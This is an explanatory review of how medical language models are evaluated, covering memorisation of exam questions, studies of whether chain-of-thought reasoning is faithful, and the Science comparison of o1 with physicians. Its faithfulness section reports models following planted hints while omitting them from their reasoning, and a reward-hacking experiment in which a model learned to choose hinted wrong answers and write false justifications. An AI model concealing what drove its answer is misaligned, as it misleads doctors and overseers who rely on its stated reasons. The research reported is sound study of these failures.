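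GPT-4's lower score on MedBullets than on MedQA could mean that the MedBullets questions are harder or that GPT-4 had memorised fewer of them. In the study, every 2026 model also scored lower on MedBullets, by 5.5 to 16.2 points, but the models reconstructed MedBullets questions about as often as MedQA questions (29.4% and 30.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus). Greater difficulty is therefore the more likely explanation for these newer models. This doesn't establish why GPT-4 scored lower, because MedBullets questions had been online for years before the 2026 models came out.

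None of these checks can detect every kind of contamination. A model trained on a discussion of a question, a translation of it, or hundreds of practice questions about the same point may answer correctly without being able to reproduce the original. Some of this is ordinary learning, similar to what medical students do with question banks. It becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict how well the model will perform on patients who don't resemble the questions.

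The most reliable safeguard is to use questions that the model can't have seen. Antaki and colleagues came close by using paywalled questions about eye disease. Researchers who compared OpenAI's o1-preview with physicians checked for memorisation by separating cases published before its training data ended from those published after. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that medical tests keep some questions private, release new ones on a fixed schedule, and report separate scores for questions newer than each model's training data.

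## Whether the written reasoning is what produces the answer

Testing a model on new questions can show that its answers don't come from memory, but not how it reaches them. Some researchers have suggested that clinicians can judge an answer by reading the reasons the model writes out. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 about 500 MedQA diagnosis questions without the answer options and told it to reason in ways that medical schools teach, for example by listing a differential diagnosis first. They argued that doctors can read a rationale in this familiar form and assess whether the diagnosis is likely to be right.

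In a sample of 100 rationales, 65% of those with a wrong diagnosis contained false logic, compared with 18% of those with a right one. GPT-4 got 78% of the questions right when it listed a differential diagnosis first. At these rates, 100 answers would include about 14 right and 14 wrong ones with false logic, and 64 right and 8 wrong ones without. If a doctor spotted all the false logic and discarded those answers, 89% of the rest would be right. That is a useful gain over 78%, but more than a third of the wrong diagnoses would remain.

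This kind of check works even if the reasons had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, because a doctor can find a flaw in an argument whatever its source. But Savage and colleagues also wanted rationales to help people see how a model's output depends on its input, which requires the rationales to be faithful. Their results gave some reason to doubt that they are. Accuracy was 76% with an ordinary chain of thought and between 72% and 78% with the four medical styles of reasoning, so the style made little difference to accuracy. One explanation they offered is that GPT-4 reached its diagnosis in some other way and then explained it in the requested style.

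### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, but they can introduce a cause themselves. They ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In an early test of this kind in 2023, Turpin and colleagues hid the bias in the prompt's worked examples. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the examples.

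In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether two models' written reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers. Some hints were statements that a Stanford professor favoured an option, and others were answers hidden in fake metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

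Training models to reason does seem to make them more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's supposed opinion 59% of the time, while a DeepSeek model without this training did so 7% of the time. Anthropic's 39% figure for R1 may be lower because it averages over several kinds of hint, while the 59% covers only one.

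More of the same training may not get models to mention the hints they use. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, with rewards for right answers. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most test set-ups it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. If developers reward medical models only for matching an answer key, some shortcuts will probably not show up in the written reasoning.

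Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a medical version with 100 MedQA questions. They added incorrect hints, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong option | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

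These hints were blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat them as information from the user. A user who typed the hint would also know about it. But in a hospital the hint could be a line in a referral letter or an old note, such as "probable muscle strain". If a model adopts that diagnosis and then argues for it from the symptoms alone, a doctor will think the second opinion is independent when it isn't. Claude's higher rate of disclosure would help that doctor, but it didn't make Claude any less likely to follow a wrong hint.

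Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler bias, making option B the right answer to each of three worked examples. This had almost no effect on the models' answers, so this older kind of bias may fail on newer models while a direct suggestion still works. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful chains even on ordinary prompts with no planted bias, where models justified their answers after the fact at rates that varied widely between commercial models.

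Anthropic acknowledges that its scenarios were contrived and its questions easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. A model may be less able to leave out what led to its answer when it must write out the steps to solve the problem.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Lanham and colleagues used eight sets of multiple-choice questions to test whether a model with 175 billion parameters needs its written reasoning to reach its answers. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of simple science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

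They also inserted mistakes into the model's chain. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The team changed the 24% to 20%. The model continued from the mistake, got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. Here the chain did determine the answer. Across the eight sets, mistakes changed answers most often on the algebra and logic problems and least often on the easy science questions.

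Two further checks ruled out some other ways chains might help. Replacing the chain with a row of dots gave the model extra computation but didn't improve its answers. Rewording the chain hardly changed accuracy, so the model wasn't relying on information hidden in the choice of words.

On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the one with 175 billion did. Larger models also relied less on their chains in addition problems, and all models relied less on them when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a larger model can often work out the answer without the steps. They recommend considering a less capable model when a faithful explanation matters, and give medical decisions as an example.

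This finding complicates the argument from scale, because a hospital that buys a larger model for its higher exam score may get written reasons that have less to do with the answers. The finding is from 2023, but *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that larger models depended less on the last part of their chains of thought. However, they were more sensitive to earlier steps.

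However, written reasoning that doesn't change the answer may still accurately describe how the model reached it. A cardiologist may recognise a heart attack at once and then list the features that made it recognisable. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful. Their tests measure how much a model depends on its written reasoning, and they had no independent record of the model's internal process to compare with the text.

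Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, applied similar tests to medical questions, using 14 models, most of them small (7 to 14 billion parameters). Accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the reasoning chains and when they didn't ask for a chain at all. They also edited the questions, for example by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding or replacing "mild" with "severe". In 72.9% of cases, the model's new chain didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

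One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the team changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. A doctor reading that chain would have good reason to distrust it. But two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change their answers. A faithful chain can also leave out a changed age if the age makes no difference to the diagnosis. The 72.9% therefore includes both cases where a model missed a relevant change and cases where it had no reason to mention an irrelevant one.

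### Deleting the evidence a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then blacked out one quotation at a time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes these deletions as removing steps from the chain, but the deleted text was part of the question. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer, although one might expect an answer to change when a finding the model cited as a reason is removed.

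The team also concluded that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but it was comparing two rates with very different denominators. ChatGPT-5 got only eight of the 100 original questions wrong. Deletions corrected a fairly large share of those eight answers and spoiled a small share of the 92 right ones. Overall accuracy fell by one to five points for all three models, so the quoted evidence was of some use.

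Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the main clinical concepts behind its answer, and the team removed them from the question one at a time. They scored each answer as

score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

The average was 23.3%, with 21.2% for right answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

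A simpler explanation is that models tend to get easy questions right, and easy questions tend to have more evidence than they need. The man with chlamydia in the MedQA example has pain on urination, recent unprotected sex, white blood cells in his urine and a culture that grows nothing. A doctor could use all four facts and still diagnose chlamydia if any one were missing, and would therefore score zero. Wrong answers are often guesses, which almost any change to the text can alter. This would also explain why the score was lower when a model gave the same answer every time.

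Bolla and colleagues' own example supports this. GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. Three of the five concepts it cited counted as real causes of its answer, but two of those, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland, were the model's own conclusions and don't appear in the case as the paper summarises it. The model also changed its answer when the team reworded the question without changing any clinical details, so its confidence in the answer was probably low from the start.

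A better test would delete several related findings together and compare the result with deleting text the model hadn't cited. Afolabi and colleagues recognise that removing single items can miss evidence that works in combination. The low percentages from these two studies are much weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the results from planted hints.

### Looking inside a model

The most direct approach is to trace the model's computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They gave it the case of a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom the doctor should ask about if limited to one, and the model answered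 visual disturbances.

That is a good question if the doctor suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The word didn't appear in the prompt, and the model hadn't written it yet. The team tested whether the model had nevertheless arrived at the diagnosis internally.

1. They trained a second network to imitate part of the first. It contained 30 million features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a disease.
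2. They traced which features influenced one another as the model read the case and chose its next word.
3. They grouped features with similar meanings, which gave a simple diagram of the likely steps.
4. They suppressed one group in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as the diagram predicted.

The diagram showed that features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and the other findings activated features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most. The preeclampsia features then activated features for its other symptoms, including vision problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a competing explanation, were also active. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question changed to whether the woman had lost her appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

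This is strong evidence that an unstated diagnosis drove the model's question. The reasons the model wrote after giving its answer were also at least partly faithful. It wrote that the findings strongly suggested preeclampsia, the same condition whose suppression changed the answer.

Another of the team's cases was less clear. A 45-year-old man had developed tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles over a month. The model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote a confident rationale about how the answer would affect the urgency of his care. Inside the model, the features for heart failure were connected to his swollen ankles and breathlessness. But features for a sudden blockage of the heart's arteries also contributed to the question, and these received only weak input from any of his symptoms. The team couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain would be in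 each condition, and the rationale alone would have given a reader no reason to doubt that it had.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even for those, the diagrams show a small fraction of what the model does. The second network is an imperfect copy of the model and doesn't explain its attention. The patients were textbook cases, and the team warns against using the results as a reason to trust medical answers without an expert.

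Other researchers have made coarser maps of where models process medical information. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* examined five models, partly by removing whole layers, and found that Llama 3.3 70B processes most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Locating this knowledge doesn't show how a model uses it to reach a diagnosis. Nobody can currently give a doctor a reliable trace of the computation behind each answer.

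### Whether this counts as reasoning

In 2021, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell called language models "stochastic parrots". In their view, a model stitches words together according to how they occur in its training text, "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the meaning. A chain of thought would then imitate reasoning that people have written down. This would explain how Anthropic's model could argue fluently for an answer it had taken from a hint.

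The preeclampsia experiment counts against the simplest version of the parrot view, because the model used an intermediate concept rather than going straight from the words in the case to a common next phrase, and interfering with that concept had a medically sensible effect. But defenders of the view can reply that the concept is a pattern learned from text, and that the model has never met a patient. If understanding requires contact with the things that words refer to, no experiment of this kind could show that a text-only model understands preeclampsia.

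Others define reasoning by what a system does. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models in the journal *eLife*, adopts the definition "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information". It uses "reasoning behaviour" for the flow of logic that leads to a conclusion. By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned about the pregnant woman, regardless of what it understood. This definition has the advantage of being testable. The review suggests checking whether models can answer harder questions by working from basic facts, such as that the heart pumps blood.

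The review is less careful about written reasoning. It says several medical models have "built-in interpretability" because they show their reasoning, though it also cites the DeepSeek-R1 example in which the written reasoning supported one option before the model chose another. Under the review's own definition, this text is only evidence about reasoning behaviour, and the planted hints show that it can leave out the decisive part. Kambhampati and colleagues (2025), cited by Afolabi and colleagues, go further and argue that people shouldn't interpret these intermediate words as human-like thought at all, even if they improve the answers.

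A third view is that models reason in some cases and take shortcuts in others, or do both at once. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer to Sacramento. But a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer. In the medical cases, the team found many rules of thumb working in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

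This mixed account fits the evidence best. It explains why models lose some but not all of their marks when researchers alter exam questions, and why a written rationale can be accurate for one patient and misleading for the next. The preeclampsia features also resemble the compressed internal representations that Krakauer and colleagues look for, though one example in one model is weak evidence. However, a doctor can't use this account to determine which route the model took to a particular answer.

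### Doctors' explanations are partly after the fact too

A dermatologist who recognises a rash at a glance may reconstruct some of the reasons afterwards, and a colleague's suggestion can shape a diagnosis without appearing in the notes. Incomplete reasons therefore shouldn't disqualify a source of advice by themselves, because the same standard would rule out doctors.

The comparison with doctors is a fair answer to anyone who demands a perfect account of a model's internal workings, but it doesn't show that models explain their reasoning as well as doctors do. Afolabi and colleagues had physicians rate the models' answers to patients' questions, but neither they nor Anthropic tested how often physicians would follow planted hints or admit to following them. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether 25% or 51% is better or worse than a typical doctor.

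Doctors who give a reason can also usually be expected to act on it with the next patient, and colleagues can notice if they don't. A model's explanation may look just as professional without being a good guide to its next answer. If thousands of clinicians use the same model, they may all encounter the same hidden weakness.

A hospital can run the same case through a model again with the referring doctor's opinion removed, an irrelevant detail changed or a group of findings deleted, and see whether the answer changes. This is a practical advantage over doctors, because a doctor who has already read the referral letter can't judge the case as if they hadn't. A second run without the letter is better evidence of whether the model relied on it than anything the model writes about its reasons.

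## Diagnosis from written cases and hospital records, compared with physicians

A model's score is hard to interpret unless we know how doctors would do on the same task, and most of the studies that altered exam questions had no doctors take the altered version. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, is one of the largest comparisons with doctors. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) released an earlier version as a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and a few figures differ between the two.

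The team ran six experiments. Five tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, on written cases. The sixth tested o1, the full version released that December, on the records of real emergency patients.

### Difficult published cases

The first experiment used 143 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. In each, an expert works through a real patient's puzzling case in front of colleagues. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases as highly curated and biased towards rare diseases or unusual presentations.

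o1-preview wrote a differential diagnosis for each case, and two physicians graded the lists on the Bond scale. A list scores 5 if it includes the exact diagnosis, 4 if it includes something very close, and 0 if nothing on it comes close. The right diagnosis earns the same score in first place or tenth. Specialists used the same scale in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* to judge how close a list came to including the final diagnosis.

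o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. On the 70 cases that earlier researchers had given to GPT-4, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

Some of these cases may have been in o1-preview's training data, which ended in October 2023. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared cases from before and after that date. The model got 79.8% of the older cases right and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.59). The AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, took this as a sign that contamination is unlikely, though still possible.

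This check for memorisation is weak because it included few newer cases. The model solved 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones, so its true advantage on older cases could be anywhere from about −10 to +23 points. Memorisation could therefore have raised the older score considerably without showing up in the comparison. But the newer cases came out after the training data ended, and the model still solved almost three quarters of them.

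The team also asked o1-preview which tests to order next. Two physicians compared its plans with what the patients' doctors had done in the 136 cases where the question made sense. They judged 87.5% of the plans exactly right, 11% helpful and 1.5% unhelpful.

### Written reasoning, management and unpublished cases

The next three experiments reused cases from earlier studies, along with the scores that doctors and GPT-4 had received in them.

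The second experiment used 20 simulated patients from a teaching programme, and the model received information about each patient in four stages. At each stage it summarised the problem, ranked the possible diagnoses and justified the ranking. Two physicians graded these write-ups on R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. The scale measures the quality of the written argument, but the model may have reached its diagnosis in some other way.

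The third used five cases about management, meaning what to do for a patient, such as which antibiotic to give or how to discuss the end of life. A panel of 25 physicians helped develop the cases and their scoring.

The fourth experiment used six diagnostic cases that have never been public, to keep them out of training data. The doctors' scores in the third and fourth experiments come from trials of GPT-4 as an aid, and those trials give separate figures for doctors who could use it.

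| Experiment | Measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 | Doctors without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Share of write-ups with a perfect score | 98% | 59% | – | 35% (attending physicians), 20% (residents) |
| Management | Median score | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases | Median score | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

The management result, 89% against 34%, became the study's most quoted figure. The preprint had reported a median of 86% for the model, and its statistical analysis estimated a lead of 49 points over doctors using conventional resources (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Brodeur said that management is probably more complex than diagnosis because it also depends on subjective factors and context, and that a reasoning model's lead there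 was therefore not surprising.

On the unpublished cases, o1-preview did not differ significantly from any comparison group. Its estimated lead over doctors with conventional resources was 20 points, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 41 (P = 0.055). With only six cases and one answer to each, this is weak evidence in either direction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, GPT-4 had a statistically significant lead of 16 points over the same doctors in the original trial.

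In the second experiment, the team also measured what share of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on the first list for 18 of the simulated patients. This share matters more for safety than how polished a write-up is. o1-preview's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of GPT-4, attending physicians or residents.

### Estimating probabilities

In the fifth experiment, o1-preview estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The team collected 100 answers per question and compared them with answers from GPT-4 and 553 practitioners, most of them physicians. The reference values came from a review of the medical literature.

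A test result should change the odds of disease by a fixed factor, the likelihood ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Each group's median answers imply a factor for the patient who had a stress test for heart disease. The reference row's factor comes from the midpoints of the two ranges.

| | Before the test | After a positive test | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
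| Reference | 1–4.4% | 2–11% | about 2.5 |
| o1-preview | 5% | 10.9% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2.5% | 68.7% | 86 |
| Practitioners | 10% | 70% | 21 |

Unlike o1-preview, GPT-4 and the practitioners treated a weak test as almost conclusive. But in a case of possible urinary infection, both models put the probability at 90% after a positive test and the practitioners put it at 80%, when the true probability was at most 8.3%.

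Across the four conditions in the preprint, o1-preview's average error was smaller than the practitioners' on 11 of 12 estimates. It was smaller than GPT-4's on 10, but often only slightly. Brodeur and colleagues considered the two models similar except on the stress test.

### Emergency patients

Hopkins and Cornelisse wrote in *AI can reason like a physician—what comes next?*, a commentary that *Science* published with the study, that matching physicians on "authentic clinical tasks is a fundamentally harder challenge" than passing exams. The study's sixth experiment came closest to such a task. The team randomly selected patients who had been admitted from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to a general ward or intensive care. The preprint covers 79 of these patients, and the *Science* article covers 76.

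o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians read each patient's record as it stood at three points in the stay and listed up to five diagnoses each time. At triage, the record held little more than a nurse's note, the main complaint and vital signs. Software rewrote all the lists in one format to hide who had produced them. Two other physicians, who had worked out the final diagnoses from the full records, graded the lists on the Bond scale. When asked to guess the source of each list, they answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time, so the blinding seems to have worked.

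The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one. The middle row comes from the preprint, and the other two come from the *Science* article.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 found the diagnosis in 51 of 76 patients, and the two physicians found it in 42 and 38. If the samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval for o1's lead over the first physician would be about −4 to 27 percentage points. Pairing the lists for each patient could give a more precise estimate, but two people would still be a small sample of physicians.

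The physicians were also internists. Panthagani (2026), in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, objected that the comparison left out emergency physicians, who have far more practice with patients about whom little is known. She was right that headlines about ER doctors were wrong. WRVO's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) carries a correction saying that the study used internal medicine doctors. She also objected that an emergency physician's first aim is to find whatever could kill the patient. An emergency physician's list of five diagnoses for chest pain will lean towards heart attacks even when heartburn is more likely, and the Bond scale gives no credit for that. She would rather know how often the model misses a deadly condition. The closest evidence in the study is the count of must-not-miss diagnoses in the simulated patients, where o1-preview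 had no clear advantage.

Brodeur and colleagues had conceded much of this in the preprint. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield also told the Science Media Centre that nobody has analysed which patients the model got wrong. The model's average accuracy would not show whether its errors fall mostly on older people or those who don't speak English.

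### Whether the scoring rewards long lists

In May 2026 a letter to *Science*, reproduced in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, made three criticisms. The first is that the scoring favours longer answers. On 101 of the published cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was right 66.3% of the time, but its first ten included the right one 81.2% of the time. One management question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items, and an answer loses no points for wrong or needless tests.

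Whether a marking scheme penalizes needless tests can determine who scores higher. Suppose a doctor orders eight tests, all on the scheme, and gets 8 points, while a model orders 30, of which 14 are on the scheme, and gets 14. If the scheme deducted half a point for each needless test, the model would get 6 points and the doctor would still get 8. Such penalties are practical, since a scheme for medical students in *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance* deducts points for inappropriate tests.

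The study's examples partly support the criticism. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful". But in another case, the model listed 20 investigations without the key test, a blood ammonia level, and scored zero.

The eLetter also argues that the model's advantage is largest where the scoring rewards listing and small or absent where it measures focused judgement. Two of its examples of focused judgement fit this claim less well than they first appear to. On the unpublished cases, where the scheme allows three diagnoses and three next steps, the model's estimated lead was 20 points, though too uncertain to be statistically significant. The other example is the count of must-not-miss diagnoses. A longer list can only raise that count, so if length were driving the results, o1-preview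 should have done especially well there.

In the emergency experiment, o1 and the physicians could each list at most five diagnoses, and o1 still led at triage. The criticism therefore most weakens the management result of 89% against 34%. But GPT-4 could also write long answers on that task and scored only 42%, so the marking scheme doesn't give high scores to every language model. Regrading the management answers with a penalty for needless items would show how much of the gap remains.

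*A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, a 2020 study of an earlier diagnostic system, started from the idea that a useful differential diagnosis must leave out diseases of little relevance, and its judges could rate a list "poor" for including unrelated ones. Shorter is not always better, though. Under *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), raters mark down irrelevant material that obscures the important points, but not extra explanation that clarifies uncertainty or safety.

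However, Lim, Kim and Lee (2025) tested 22 models in *H-DDx* and found that checking only whether the correct diagnosis is on the list underestimates the models, because a nearly correct diagnosis scores no better than a completely wrong one. Their measure gives partial credit for a diagnosis in the same branch of the standard classification of diseases as the correct one. Human raters already do something similar with the Bond scale.

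Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyDx*, show how far the choice of rule can change the ranking. They gave models the records of emergency patients up to the moment of admission and scored the lists with three measures:

precision = matching diagnoses / diagnoses the model listed

recall = matching diagnoses / diagnoses in the answer key

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A long list of diagnoses can score higher than a short one on recall but lower on F1. If the answer key has two diagnoses, a list of five that includes both has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. A list containing only one diagnosis, which is correct, has a recall of 0.5, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

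The best of the general models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, reached an F1 of about 0.40 on 6,975 admissions. A model with 4 billion parameters that the team had trained on the same kind of records reached 0.51. The large general models led on recall when the models could list many diagnoses. The small model had probably learned, among other things, how few diagnoses the answer key contains for each patient. It had also learned to use the rest of the record, since its F1 fell to 0.34 when the team gave it only the patient's basic details and main complaint.

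### Whether borrowed comparisons inflate the gap

The second criticism is that five of the six experiments took their physician scores from earlier publications. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* says in its summary that those physicians had worked on different cases, but this is wrong for most of the experiments. According to the preprint, o1-preview was given the same five management cases, six unpublished cases, 20 simulated patients and probability questions as the earlier participants.

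The concern about different graders is more justified. In the management experiment, two physicians graded only o1-preview's five answers, so they must have known that a model had written them. Another team had graded the doctors' 375 answers earlier. Graders who applied the marking scheme slightly more generously could add several points, but they would have to be far more generous to add 49. The earlier graders had also given GPT-4 only 42%, so o1-preview probably still has a large advantage over those doctors under this scheme. The exact size of that advantage is very uncertain, particularly with only one model answer per case.

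The emergency experiment avoids the problem, since the same blinded graders scored the models and the physicians.

### Whether the advantage shrinks as information accumulates

The third criticism is that o1's lead shrinks as doctors learn more about a patient, and that by hospital admission o1 no longer differs significantly from the first physician. This is correct for the first physician, whose gap with o1 fell from 11.8 to 2.6 points. But the second physician still trailed o1 by 11.8 points at admission, down from 17.1, which does not fit the eLetter's description of equivalence.

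As with the exam scores, some of the change in the gap is arithmetic. o1's odds of finding the diagnosis were 2.0 times the second physician's at triage and nearly the same, 1.9 times, at admission. Compared with the first physician's, they fell from 1.7 times to 1.2 times. With 76 patients, even that drop could be due to chance.

Another reason for the gap to close is that the admission notes contained the treating team's own assessment and plan. A physician or model reading them could often adopt a diagnosis that another doctor had already made, so the last stage partly tested how well they read the notes.

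In two other studies, models did much better when the record already mentioned the diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues built CaBot, a system that lets a reasoning model search the medical literature, and gave it referral letters for 72 patients whose doctors had been unable to diagnose them. Running on GPT-5.4, CaBot named the specific diagnosis or gene for 46 of them, although for most of the 72 the reference answer was only a leading hypothesis. It named the diagnosis in only eight of the 26 cases where the letter didn't mention it. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in emergency records. General models recovered 37% to 65% of the diagnoses that appeared word for word in the text, but only 3% to 31% of those they had to infer.

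More information about a case can widen one model's lead over another. Buckley and colleagues also revealed 377 published cases one event at a time to GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model. After the first event, o3's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 27% of cases, and GPT-4o's did in 24%. By the fifth event, o3's accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15. No physicians took part, so the experiment doesn't show how their accuracy would have changed.

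Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, came closest to answering the critics in June 2026. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, he told Narang (2026) that the models' diagnostic performance is "not just an artifact of the evaluation mechanisms like vignettes", because it holds with real clinical data. The triage result supports him, but it doesn't address the complaint about the management scores, which come from written cases. He also said models are good at integrating information a physician has curated but poor at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining the patient and calling people who might know more. He acknowledged to WRVO that o1 would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

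In the preprint, the team reported "superhuman" performance in every experiment. In the *Science* article, as quoted by epocrates, they wrote more cautiously that language models "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning".

### Progress between GPT-4 and o1-preview

The study is fairly strong evidence that models improved. o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on the published cases, the written reasoning and, above all, management. It did not clearly beat GPT-4 on must-not-miss diagnoses, most of the probability estimates, or the unpublished cases, where GPT-4's score of 92% left little room for improvement.

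The published cases may favour o1-preview over GPT-4. All 70 cases that both models attempted were published before o1-preview's training data ended, but many were probably published after GPT-4's ended. If memorisation helped, it helped o1-preview more.

None of these results can be attributed to model size, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters o1-preview or GPT-4 has, and either could be the larger. o1-preview was also the company's first model to reason step by step, according to Harvard Magazine, and the team ran it with reasoning effort set to high and a limit of 65,536 tokens per answer. It therefore combined training to reason, longer answers and newer data. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to test several sizes of one model on the same patient cases, with the same training and reasoning limit, much as Singhal and colleagues did with PaLM on exam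 questions.

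## Gathering information and deciding under uncertainty

o1 diagnosed emergency patients from records that nurses and doctors had already filled in. A clinician with a new patient has to collect that information first, and can't base the diagnosis on findings that nobody looked for.

Even with all the textbook information about the infection, a model could have missed the diagnosis in the man with chlamydia if nobody had asked him about travel.

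### Choosing the next test and knowing when to stop

When clinicians don't have a prepared case, they diagnose by repeatedly asking, testing and revising, and at each step they must choose what to do next or stop. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this process decades ago. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that these researchers built expert-level systems for kidney disease, pathology and trauma, but that the systems never spread widely because experts had to supply detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases.

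A useful test separates the candidates that are still plausible. One common measure of the remaining uncertainty, in bits, is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each candidate and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose three diseases have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which gives 1.49 bits. A $50 blood test is always positive in the first disease and always negative in the others. Half the time it settles the matter, and half the time it leaves two candidates at 60% and 40%, or 0.97 bits. On average it removes one bit. A $1,500 scan that tells all three diseases apart removes all 1.49, but doing the blood test first means that only half the patients need the scan, so the average cost falls from $1,500 to $800.

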